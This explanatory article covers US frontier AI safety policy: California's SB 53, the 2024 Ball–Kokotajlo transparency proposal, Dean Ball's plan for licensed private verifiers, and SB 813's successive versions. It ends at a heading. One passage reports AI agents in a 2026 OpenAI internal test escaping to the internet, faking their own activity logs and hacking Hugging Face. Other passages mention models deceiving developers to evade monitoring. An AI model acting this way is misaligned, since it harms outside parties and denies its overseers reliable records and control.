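# Private governance and independent verification as an alternative to prescribing the content of AI safety frameworks

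## Safety frameworks and the Ball–Kokotajlo transparency proposal of 2024

Lawmakers in the United States disagree about who should decide whether frontier developers are careful enough. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few other companies are frontier developers, meaning they build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of them publish a safety framework, which explains how the company assesses and limits the severe risks of its models. A framework typically names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to give expert help with a biological weapon, and the precautions the company will take if tests find them. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, and the dispute is over what the law should add.

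### Three things a law can do

A law can specify what a safety framework must contain, or it can leave the content to the developer and require only publication. A third option is to set an outcome, such as an acceptably low risk of catastrophe, and let private verifiers judge whether a developer achieves it. A private verifier is any private body that government licenses or designates to check AI developers. Dean Ball's 2025 plan for licensed private certifiers and California's SB 813 are both based on this kind of verification. SB 813 initially proposed a liability shield but was changed to a system of voluntary designation.

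California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, lists what a safety framework must contain and requires developers to publish it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the enacted text. The law's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping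 control.

The framework has to cover ten topics. Four concern risk assessment: the capability thresholds that signal catastrophic risk, the mitigations the developer applies, its review of both before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, and its use of outside assessors. The other six are:

- the use of national, international and industry standards
- the updating of the framework
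- the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- the response to critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- the risks of the developer's own internal use of its models

This list specifies the topics a framework must cover but leaves the substance to the developer, so in practice SB 53 is much closer to a publication law than to a safety code. For example, a company must describe how it "approaches" outside assessment, but it does not have to hire an assessor or set its thresholds at any particular level.

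The remaining duties are also mostly about information. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played in them. By default, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must explain the redactions as far as those concerns permit. Only the Attorney General can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

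Tort liability is the duty to pay damages for wrongfully causing harm. Someone injured with the help of an AI model can sue its developer, and in an ordinary negligence case must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. A safe harbor protects a developer from liability if it meets stated conditions, even where a jury might have found it careless. A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care gives less protection, because the court assumes that the developer was careful but the plaintiff can still win by proving otherwise. SB 53 offers developers neither protection, and its final provisions preserve all existing rights and remedies, so a company that files every document on time can still lose in court.

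### An article by two opponents

SB 53 followed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down promptly, test them for safety and undergo annual third-party audits.

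Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, had been one of the bill's better-known critics, while Daniel Kokotajlo had supported it. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI for about two years, mostly on forecasting and planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas). He left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign exit papers with a secret non-disparagement clause, even though refusing put his vested shares at risk. OpenAI changed the policy after a public outcry, and he kept the shares.

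On 15 October 2024, Ball and Kokotajlo published a joint proposal in Time, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. They wrote that they still disagreed about SB 1047, but both were concerned that the most advanced research now happens inside a few companies that rarely publish it. As a result, the public and even many specialists do not know what they are supposed to regulate or leave alone. They warned that an uninformed public might pass harmful laws or fail to pass necessary ones. A company might also build a system of world-changing power more or less in secret, known at most to a few people at the top of government, and they thought such secrecy was incompatible with a republic. They proposed four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment.

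Under the first measure, a developer would tell the public when it first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, as defined by the developer's own safety plan, without revealing the method behind it. The federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement instead, without naming the company. In a joint interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, Ball gave the example of Anthropic finding that a model had moved from the second to the third of its safety levels. The measure was meant to provide early warning, and later law fell furthest short of the proposal on this point. SB 53 ties public disclosure to deployment, which may come months after the discovery. Developers report what they learn about models used only in-house to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and a California Assembly committee analysis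 lists that confidentiality among the late changes to the bill. Voluntary disclosure was no more reliable. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, from 2025, reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no safety report at all.

The second measure concerned the goals that developers train into their models. OpenAI had already published its "model spec", which describes how ChatGPT should behave, and Anthropic had published the "constitution" it uses in training and the standing instructions it gives its model Claude. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted every frontier developer to publish such documents. Users could then tell a fault from an intended behavior, outsiders could spot mistakes in the documents, and citizens would know what principles guide systems that may become part of the economy and government.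 In the interview, Kokotajlo worried that a model obeys its developer's instructions before its user's, and that developers often tell it to keep those instructions secret. He considered this a minor nuisance in a chatbot but terrifying in an AGI that everybody consults and whose real agenda only a few executives know. SB 53 requires developers to state only a model's intended uses and general restrictions, so publishing training goals has remained a company's choice under that law.

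The third proposal was for companies to publish safety cases. A safety case is a developer's argument that a particular model will pursue its intended goals, or at least that it will not cause a catastrophe. Scientists and the public could criticize these documents, which would be redacted where necessary, but no regulator would have to approve them. Kokotajlo admitted that critics had accused him of "safety washing", because other industries use the term "safety case" for something far more rigorous. He thought a single paragraph would be enough for GPT-4, saying that the model was not capable enough to take over anything. As models improved, readers would demand experiments and evidence, above all that a model was not merely pretending to share its developers' aims. He had heard such questions debated in OpenAI's cafeteria and wanted academics to join in. SB 53 adopted part of this proposal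 by making public the risk summaries that accompany a new model, but a summary of test results is not an argument that the model is safe. The proposal also covered models inside the companies, for which SB 53 gives the public nothing.

Ball thought the last measure, protection for whistleblowers, was essential whatever happened to the rest. Without government audits, employees are the people who can tell whether a company is following its published plan. He and Kokotajlo wanted employees to be able to go privately to a government body without fear of a lawsuit, and proposed starting from SB 1047's provisions. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, objected that a company could push out the likely whistleblowers. Ball conceded he was betting that enough of the roughly 250 people who matter most at these companies would have integrity and be too valuable to lose.

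SB 53 enacted narrow whistleblower protection. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But covered employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Assembly analysis shows that contractors lost their protection late in the process, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported critics' complaints about the narrowed eligibility. The narrowing seems serious for a scheme that relies on insiders for enforcement.

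### Why they agreed, and whether disclosure is enough

The two men wanted transparency for different reasons. Ball doubted that anyone could write good rules for the next few years, because he thought rules often worsen the problem they address. He preferred that companies largely govern themselves while better information improved everyone's incentives. Kokotajlo wanted government to take decisions about frontier AI away from the companies, and saw disclosure as preparation for "more competent weighty regulations" later. They also disagreed about OpenAI, which Ball thought fairly responsible. But Ball did not think his hunch about a company's culture should settle policy, and neither man claimed to know whether developers could manage, without a clear plan, to make AI systems reliably pursue the intended goals. Each could support transparency without giving up his forecast. In 2025 Ball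 called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices" in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reported that he joined OpenAI in June 2026 to lead a new policy team.

The main objection is that disclosure alone doesn't enable anyone to check or stop a developer. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that under SB 53 a company could publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing, and could drop any promise by publishing a new version. If the company discovered a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market, the act would not require it to reduce that risk. No one verifies compliance systematically, so enforcement depends on journalists, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

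The group overstates parts of its argument. SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding while it is in effect, forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and gives a developer 30 days to publish and justify any material change. A company that promises outside testing and skips it has broken the law. But the Attorney General first has to find out, and the maximum fine for a violation is no more than 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. The group is right on its central point, that the law allows companies to make weak promises.

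In the summer of 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, AI agents exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet without authorization, faked parts of their own activity logs and hacked Hugging Face, an outside company. The state said that this did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The statute's wording helps explain why. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only where this demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", a standard that a company can dispute at length. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

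The public learned of it anyway, because OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each published a report. Tougher proposals followed. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported in August that OpenAI itself had asked the state to expand SB 53's safeguards. In November a state report recommended baseline standards set by the state, compulsory independent verification and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Kokotajlo had hoped for roughly this sequence, with information first and weightier rules later. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53 on similar grounds, as a first step that produces evidence for later policy. The defense is fair, but it is awkward that the crucial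 evidence in this case came from voluntary reports and not from the duty to report incidents.

In 2024, Labenz asked both men why they did not also propose letting outsiders inspect models during training. Kokotajlo immediately agreed that outsiders should. Ball accepted the need for an outside check but expected government to do it very badly. He hoped that private institutions would develop to do it instead, much as insurance had developed around merchant shipping. Kokotajlo replied that he favored government only because he saw no better option, and that he would welcome one.

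### Kokotajlo's plan of 2026

Kokotajlo's position has since moved a long way. In July 2026, he and five co-authors at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he runs, published AI 2040, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) was the first to report it. The proposal centers on "Plan A", a verified agreement between the United States and China. The interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists "total research transparency" among the plan's four principles.

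In 2024, a developer would have announced a new capability without disclosing how it was developed. Under Plan A, the algorithms, code, experiments and training runs behind it also become public almost immediately. Model weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive items stay inside guarded data centers, where a cap of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data makes it hard to smuggle the weights out. Anyone could buy computing time in those centers and run experiments on partially trained models.

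Part of the plan's reasoning dates from 2024. Officials judging a safety case can consult few experts with current knowledge besides the company's own staff, who have a conflict of interest, whereas open research lets any competent outsider look for flaws. The plan adds that companies have little reason to race for algorithms they cannot keep to themselves. The drawback is that algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects elsewhere. Kokotajlo and his colleagues guess, very roughly, that 67 percent of it would leak, against 47 percent if auditors filtered what left the data centers and 14 percent under strict secrecy. They accept the leakage because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects, and they expect leading companies and much of the US executive branch to dislike the plan.

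It would also break the terms of the 2024 agreement. Ball said in the joint interview that he worried about "socializing the intellectual property of these companies", which matters for national security and economic competition. He also said he did not want everything inside OpenAI to become public knowledge.

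## Dean Ball's 2025 plan for licensed private certifiers

In 2024 Ball only hoped that private institutions would develop to check AI companies, but by early 2025 he was designing them. His essay *On Private Governance* starts from the premise that nobody yet knows how to govern AI. No one can formally measure whether a system is safe or reliable, and policymakers can state their goals only vaguely, so the first rules will probably be wrong and soon out of date. Private bodies can revise a bad rule quickly. Ball did not want government to have the same freedom, because a state that can imprison people should follow rules they can predict. He admitted that his approach requires the public to trust the AI field to play a large part in governing itself, but he thought the risk worth taking if companies were transparent and government supervised the private bodies.

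If nobody can measure safety, a private certificate rests on guesswork just as a public rule does. Ball answered that several private bodies could try different methods at once, and that lawmakers could later adopt whatever worked.

In the same essay, Ball announced that he was becoming a fellow at Fathom, a new AI governance nonprofit. When he published a first version of his plan, he disclosed that it drew on his work there and that Fathom might pursue state policy on the subject. He also said he had played no part in political efforts on any legislation and had not drafted, edited or reviewed the text of any bill. This disclaimer matters because California's SB 813 follows the same model.

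### A market in regulators

Ball took much of the design from *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In a regulatory market, the government licenses and supervises private regulators. Companies choose among them by cost and efficiency, and can switch if they find a better one. Hadfield and Clark expected these regulators to invent new ways of checking compliance, some of them using AI.

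Their version requires every company in a regulated field to buy oversight, while Ball's lets a developer decline and face the risk of lawsuits instead. He saw this as a useful experiment because some people believe lawsuits are a lighter burden than certification, and developers' choices would show whether they are right. But a developer will choose whichever system is less burdensome for it, and the people a model might harm have no say, so the experiment would show which system suits companies rather than which one protects everyone else.

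Asked for a working example, Ball pointed to the Alternative Investment Market, part of the London Stock Exchange. A company can list there only if it hires a "nominated adviser", a private firm that confirms it meets the admission rules, oversees it afterwards and reports breaches to the exchange. The advisers compete for clients, but companies must hire one, so the example fits Hadfield and Clark's proposal better than Ball's.

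### How certification would work

In April, Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, set out the full design. It has seven elements:

1. A legislature authorizes a government commission to license private verifiers that have technical and legal credibility and have demonstrated their independence from industry.
2. A developer may seek certification from a licensed verifier. The verifier publishes its own safety and security standards, certifies that the developer meets them and audits it once a year.
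3. A certified developer has a safe harbor from tort liability for harm that results when other people misuse its models.
4. The commission periodically audits each verifier and decides whether to renew its license.
5. The safe harbor does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. A verifier can withdraw protection from a developer that does not comply.
7. The commission can revoke the license of a negligent verifier, for instance one that ignored violations.

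A federal commission would include officials such as the director of the AI Safety Institute and members appointed by Congress and the President. It could approve verifiers, investigate them and revoke their licenses, but Ball did not want it to have broad power to write rules. The verifiers would decide what a careful developer has to do. They would need staff who understand frontier AI, many of whom would come from the companies under review. Ball therefore suggested making verifiers' employees sell their shares, barring recent industry staff from verifiers' boards, or capping the proportion of staff with an industry background.

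The first version of the plan offered certified developers protection from all tort liability in the state. In the April paper, the protection covers only misuse by users. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to defraud thousands of people, the victims could not sue the developer. They could still sue if the model escaped from an internal test and defrauded them by itself. The 2026 hack of Hugging Face began in an internal test at OpenAI, so it would probably have fallen outside the safe harbor. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

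This is still a large concession. A terrorist attack planned with a model counts as misuse by a user, so a certified developer that was careless but not grossly negligent would owe the victims nothing. Ball offered two ways to soften the rule. The first was to end full protection at a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above it, the developer would have only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection at all. A neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit. The second was to replace the safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption covering every kind of tort claim. Ball expected some companies to decline to participate if they were offered only that presumption.

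### Why not a public regulator, or the courts?

Ball worried that groups threatened by AI would capture a single agency with power over all frontier AI. He was at least as worried about this as about capture by the AI industry itself, the kind of risk economists who study regulation often warn about. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and other well-organized groups, and such an agency would give them one place to lobby. They might persuade it, for example, to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with that profession's work. Ball thought elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. He also doubted that Congress would pay for a good agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips, has outdated computer systems and too little money even though both parties support its mission.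 And developers might not share sensitive safety information with an agency that could use it against them.

Ball's commission is also a single public body, which weakens this argument. Denying it the power to write rules makes it less attractive to lobbyists, but it must still recognize lax verifiers, which takes much of the expertise that Ball doubts government will fund. Private verifiers may struggle to find experts as well. In 2025 Ball conceded that the British and American AI safety institutes had hired capable people, and in 2026 he put more weight on the higher salaries that private bodies can pay. But higher pay moves experts between employers more readily than it creates new ones, and Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reported that too few people have the skills to staff a strong verification system.

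Ball accepted that tort law should govern most uses of AI, but he objected to using it against developers for what their customers do. Under a negligence rule, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would set the standard of care, in whatever order cases arrived. Most tort suits end in dismissal or settlement, so few would produce a precedent. Plaintiffs would also go after the richest company involved. Ball's example was Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that ran partly on an Anthropic model. If someone's use of it caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its share of the blame. He noted that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal program for vaccine injuries. Liability can also give a developer a reason to keep quiet about an unlikely danger that is expensive to fix, so that it can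 later argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

Ball also compared AI developers to telephone companies, which victims of phone fraud cannot sue. The comparison is weak because a telephone company does not shape what its customers say, whereas a developer trains its model, tests it and can often monitor how people use it. Ball himself argues elsewhere in the paper that developers must help prevent misuse because the police could not cope with 10,000 AI-assisted frauds a day. The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* would place liability mainly on developers, on the ground that this costs society least.

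A yearly audit also covers only the dangers the verifier has thought of, while the prospect of paying damages gives a developer a reason to look for others. Ball's argument that juries lack expertise is stronger, but it mostly supports giving them a standard to work from. His rebuttable presumption would do that without removing the threat of damages.

### Companies A and B under Regulator C

If developers can choose their verifier, they may all choose the most lenient one. Verifiers would then compete by being lenient, which economists call a race to the bottom.

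Ball's paper gives an example of why a company might avoid a lenient certifier. Companies A and B both build frontier models, and both seek certification from Private Regulator C, which has a reputation for leniency. C supervises B badly, and B's models cause a major harm. The commission then revokes C's license, and both companies lose their safe harbor, even though A did nothing wrong. Because A can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid C in the first place.

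A developer gains by choosing certifier C if the yearly savings from lenient supervision exceed the expected loss. That loss is the chance of a scandal among C's clients, times the chance that the commission then revokes C's license, times the cost of going without protection. As more developers choose C, a scandal becomes more likely, which should make C less attractive. But the commission also becomes less likely to revoke C's license, because doing so would hurt more companies that had behaved well.

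Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all used C. Revoking its license would expose the leading American developers to lawsuits at the same time. Ball wrote that a single bad ruling could set back the American industry during a contest with China, and a commission that shared his view would hesitate to revoke the license. The companies would know this, and might feel safer with C because their competitors used it too.

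Even then, the threat would be credible, because revocation would only return developers to their current legal position, without closing any company or withdrawing any model. A commission might well do that after a bad enough disaster. In the first version of the plan, Ball expected an innocent company to find another verifier while the guilty one struggled to, so A might lose its protection only temporarily.

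Leniency that never leads to a disaster is harder to deter. Ball called revocation a blunt instrument and wanted the commission to save it for serious misconduct, but his paper gives the commission no fine or other smaller penalty for milder cases. The paper also doesn't specify whether revocation would apply to harm that had already occurred. If it did not, B could keep its protection for the disaster that cost C its license, unless a court found B reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

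A sympathetic critic on the forum LessWrong proposed that verifiers post capital before they certify anyone, because the risk of losing money they have already put up deters more than the risk of losing future fees. The capital could also compensate victims. The critic thought a damage threshold was essential but $500 million was far too high, and suggested starting at two or three times $23.8 million, the median of jury awards above $10 million. The proposal would also require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to study the test results. These changes would improve the incentives in Ball's example, though a large deposit would make it harder for new verifiers to enter the market.

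### Security, lawsuits and other objections

In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Anton Leicht responded to the first version of the plan, which offered broader protection. He supported a market-led approach but doubted that the plan would work when it mattered most. He argued that a company that believes it is about to release a world-changing system has little reason to fear a later lawsuit and could leave the scheme. He considered such cases unlikely but thought they included many of the worst outcomes. A government can take stronger measures before release, whereas a voluntary certifier has little standing to confront a company. The state would therefore need its own expertise, which Leicht feared it would lose if private bodies did the routine work.

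He also expected national security concerns to make the government a gatekeeper again. Officials might exempt sensitive models from private oversight, or require verifiers to meet expensive secrecy standards, which would in effect let the government choose the verifiers. The government took on a similar role in June 2026, though by different means. Ball's *What Should Be Done* describes how the Trump administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and how OpenAI's GPT 5.6 appeared to be limited to a few American companies at the government's request. Ball wrote that nobody knew what a developer had to do to win approval.

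No licensed verifiers existed yet, so the episode did not test his plan. Officials who feared for national security probably would not have yielded to a private certificate. Ball thought they needed a safety standard, because they would keep refusing until they had some basis for judging a model safe.

Leicht's last objection was that the plan works only while developers fear lawsuits. Policymakers would therefore have a reason to leave a bad liability system unreformed, and makers of other new technologies would suffer under it too. Ball replied that he rejected the "casino" of random liability. Leicht answered that the plan keeps that liability in place to scare developers into joining. The objection also applies to the April paper, which offers developers less protection than the first version did and so relies more on their fear of the remaining lawsuits.

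Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, found much of the plan appealing. He commented on a copy of the first version, Ball answered some of the comments, and Brundage published the exchange, without a conclusion, as *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*. He wrote that he was no longer sure he endorsed all his comments, partly because Ball's replies were thoughtful, but that he had more to say in response.

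Ball later worked on oversight that developers could not decline. He co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) with Brundage, Dreksler and many others. The paper called for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage introduced a nonprofit he co-founded to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal".

### Ball's later positions

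Ball has consistently wanted to regulate companies instead of individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers, regardless of which models they build or how people use them. Ball had already given several reasons in the April paper. Developers alter their models almost weekly, and a threshold based on today's most advanced models will soon catch much smaller firms. Some thresholds had also missed the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to additional training after the initial run. A law aimed at the company can also cover its internal use of models and its research practices.

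Ball's draft of a federal statute moved further from private verification. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years to publish a safety framework. Although Ball advocated private standards, his draft lists what the framework must describe. The list is more detailed than SB 53's and includes the conditions for halting training and the controls on who can authorize a training run. Private verifiers appear only in one item, which requires a developer to describe when and how it will use outside assessors, including any verification organizations that state or federal law recognizes.

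The draft's opening findings describe the tort tradition as better suited than "static regulations or licensure" to fast-changing AI, whereas the April paper called tort liability "ill-suited" to frontier development. Under the draft, a court hearing a common-law case should consider how the developer distributed the model, for instance as a download or as an online service, and who had the practical ability and legal authority to control the system when it caused harm. But the section on such cases creates no new claim or defense, sets no presumption for either side and does not change the burden of proof.

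The draft is closer in substance to the 2024 article in Time. Developers of models for children, and of very popular products that minors may use, would have to publish the principles that govern their models' behavior. The first time a model crossed a dangerous-capability threshold would count as a critical safety incident.

In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ball still favored private governance mechanisms and called most current governance proposals premature, even though he put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. By then he had worked in the White House as a senior adviser on AI policy, according to his biography at the Foundation for American Innovation (2026).

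Ball proposed licensed verifiers again in *What Should Be Done*, which he wrote shortly before starting at OpenAI and while still affiliated with Fathom. He wanted Congress to turn the state transparency laws into national ones, and private auditors to check whether developers follow their own frameworks. The auditors would also examine how companies manage the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Government could make certification compulsory for the largest developers, or reward it with a safe harbor or access to government contracts. Protection from lawsuits, the main inducement in his 2025 plan, was now one option among several. Ball expected large corporate customers and insurers to avoid uncertified developers even without a legal requirement. He praised a draft of the federal Great American AI Act as very close to what he had in mind.

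In the 2025 plan the auditors wrote the standards, but now they would begin by checking each company against a document it had written itself. Ball called this a "legitimate criticism" but replied that the leading developers are currently best placed to write good frameworks, that frameworks will improve only with experience, and that there is not much time. Auditors working inside the companies would learn quickly and might agree on best practices within a few years. Until then, a developer could pass its audit by promising very little, the weakness that Americans for Responsible Innovation identified in SB 53. Ball wrote that he was "currently neutral" on whether private bodies or a government agency should eventually write the standards.

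## California's SB 813, from liability shield to voluntary designation

In March 2025, the month before Ball published his full plan, Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator from Pleasanton, proposed legislation on the same model in California. He replaced the text of SB 813, which had concerned how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, with a scheme in which private panels of experts would write safety standards and certify the AI developers that met them. According to his office's *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, the standards would be public and voluntary, and certified developers would be eligible for "certain legal protections". Gillian Hadfield and Ball both praised the bill, and Ball argued that existing policymakers could not be expected to design a regime for advanced AI.

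Fathom, the nonprofit that Ball had joined as a fellow, sponsored the bill, which in California means that it promoted the proposal from outside the legislature. Alongside its *Open Letter* supporting SB 813, Fathom states that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. The bill originally called private verifiers "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", or MROs, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO". Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify and that it was one of them. The sponsor therefore wanted a law that could give it authority over AI developers and perhaps income from them, since its donation policy does not cover fees.

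McNerney also linked the bill to a panel of frontier AI experts that Governor Newsom had requested. A week before the announcement, the panel had released a report that called for more transparency and for third-party assessment of AI. When Newsom signed the final version in 2026, McNerney said in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that it put "one of the primary recommendations" of the panel into law. The law does so only in part, because it creates a way to approve assessors but doesn't require anyone to be assessed.

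### Five versions of one bill

The bill's design changed four times before it became law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official summaries of the successive versions, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the enacted text, Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes. From January 2026, the bill called a private verifier an "independent verification organization", or IVO.

| Version | Supervising body | Verifier's task | Effect in court |
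|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Attorney General | MROs set standards and certify developers and their systems | Complete defense for a certified system, except for intentional misconduct |
| 1 May 2025 | Attorney General | MROs certify particular models and applications | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| 5 January 2026 | A state AI commission in the Government Operations Agency | IVOs certify models and applications | None |
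| 16 June 2026 | A seven-member commission in the Business and Consumer Services Agency | IVOs judge systems against the commission's advanced standards | No liability solely for missing a standard |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | IVOs assess risks by methods they propose | No liability solely for missing a standard; an audit is relevant but not conclusive |

### Immunity for certified systems

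Under the first version, the Attorney General had to designate at least one MRO, for three years at a time. An applicant would submit a plan for auditing developers and addressing particular dangers, such as biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Attorney General could reject the plan but not modify it. Each year the applicant would audit its own independence from the AI industry and report the results.

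Under SB 813, if a certified system injured someone, the certificate was a complete defense unless the misconduct was intentional. This went much further than Ball's April paper, which covered only misuse by other people and made an exception for gross negligence. The bill also protected companies that merely used the certified product.

Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee described a hypothetical company that buys a certified AI application for its fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway, killing a pedestrian. The family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The bill's only penalty would be the MRO's possible loss of its designation. Staff added that companies using certified products would have a reason not to examine them, because knowledge of a danger might later help to prove intent. Ball had argued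 that liability encourages developers to keep quiet about unlikely dangers. By the staff's reasoning, immunity would similarly encourage the developers' customers to avoid learning about dangers.

Staff also expected a race to the bottom, since MROs would compete for the business of the developers they certified. They contrasted the bill with SB 1047, which would have set a minimum for developers, and thought SB 813 would instead set a ceiling because a developer would do just enough to keep its certificate.

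A coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity pointed out that the defense would apply even if the state was already taking action against the MRO that had issued the certificate. They wanted lawmakers to regulate AI directly, like any other product that can do great harm. They also noted that the Attorney General had to designate an MRO even if no applicant was good enough, and they doubted that any organization except perhaps Fathom could qualify.

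The trial lawyers' association, Consumer Attorneys of California, argued that courts already consider whether a company followed industry standards. A developer that met a good MRO's standards could tell the jury so without any new law. The association's members have a financial interest in lawsuits, but the argument is sound. A shield would spare a careful developer the expense and uncertainty of a trial, but it would affect the outcome most when the certificate was poor evidence of care.

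Trade groups whose members stood to gain the immunity opposed the bill too. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to approve MROs, and complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" had no objective meaning. TechNet, which represents technology companies, wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. It also objected that the independence rules would exclude the industry's own experts.

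A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill, telling the committee that AI changes too quickly for a traditional agency to regulate and that independent experts could write strong standards while still answering to government. The scholars and researchers who signed the letter Fathom published called the bill "a novel and promising approach". These are reasons to let private experts set standards, but they are not reasons to make the victims of a certified system bear their own losses.

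### The presumption of reasonable care

McNerney agreed to give up the immunity, and the Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10–0 on 29 April 2025. Under the new text, a court would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if the system held an MRO's certification at the time of the injury. Companies that only used the system would get no protection. The Attorney General would also have to set minimum requirements for MROs' plans and write conflict-of-interest rules, including rules requiring MROs to disclose their donors and their income from certification.

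The new protection was weak. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. A plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so they would bring that evidence even without the presumption. The committee's staff warned that the presumption might even encourage lawsuits from people who otherwise would not sue, at a cost to the state of about $10,500 for each eight-hour day in court.

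The Appropriations Committee had the bill on its agenda in May 2025 but did not pass it until 22 January 2026, by 5 votes to 2. By then McNerney had rewritten it again, replacing the Attorney General with a new state commission and removing the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) gives no reason for the removal, and its cost estimate, carried over from the previous year, still describes the presumption.

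The original bargain, oversight in exchange for protection from lawsuits, ended in January 2026. IVOs would still certify systems and withdraw certificates, but developers would need a reason other than legal protection to seek one. TechNet now complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". Judiciary staff had suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers and government purchasers might be incentive enough. Fathom compared IVOs to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting standards, and to the LEED certificates for green buildings. The accounting comparison is a poor fit because federal regulators make public companies follow the board's standards. LEED is closer, since many building developers seek the certificate to impress tenants and buyers, though tenants can probably judge a building's efficiency more easily than customers can judge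 an AI model's safety.

The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7.

### A commission to write the standards

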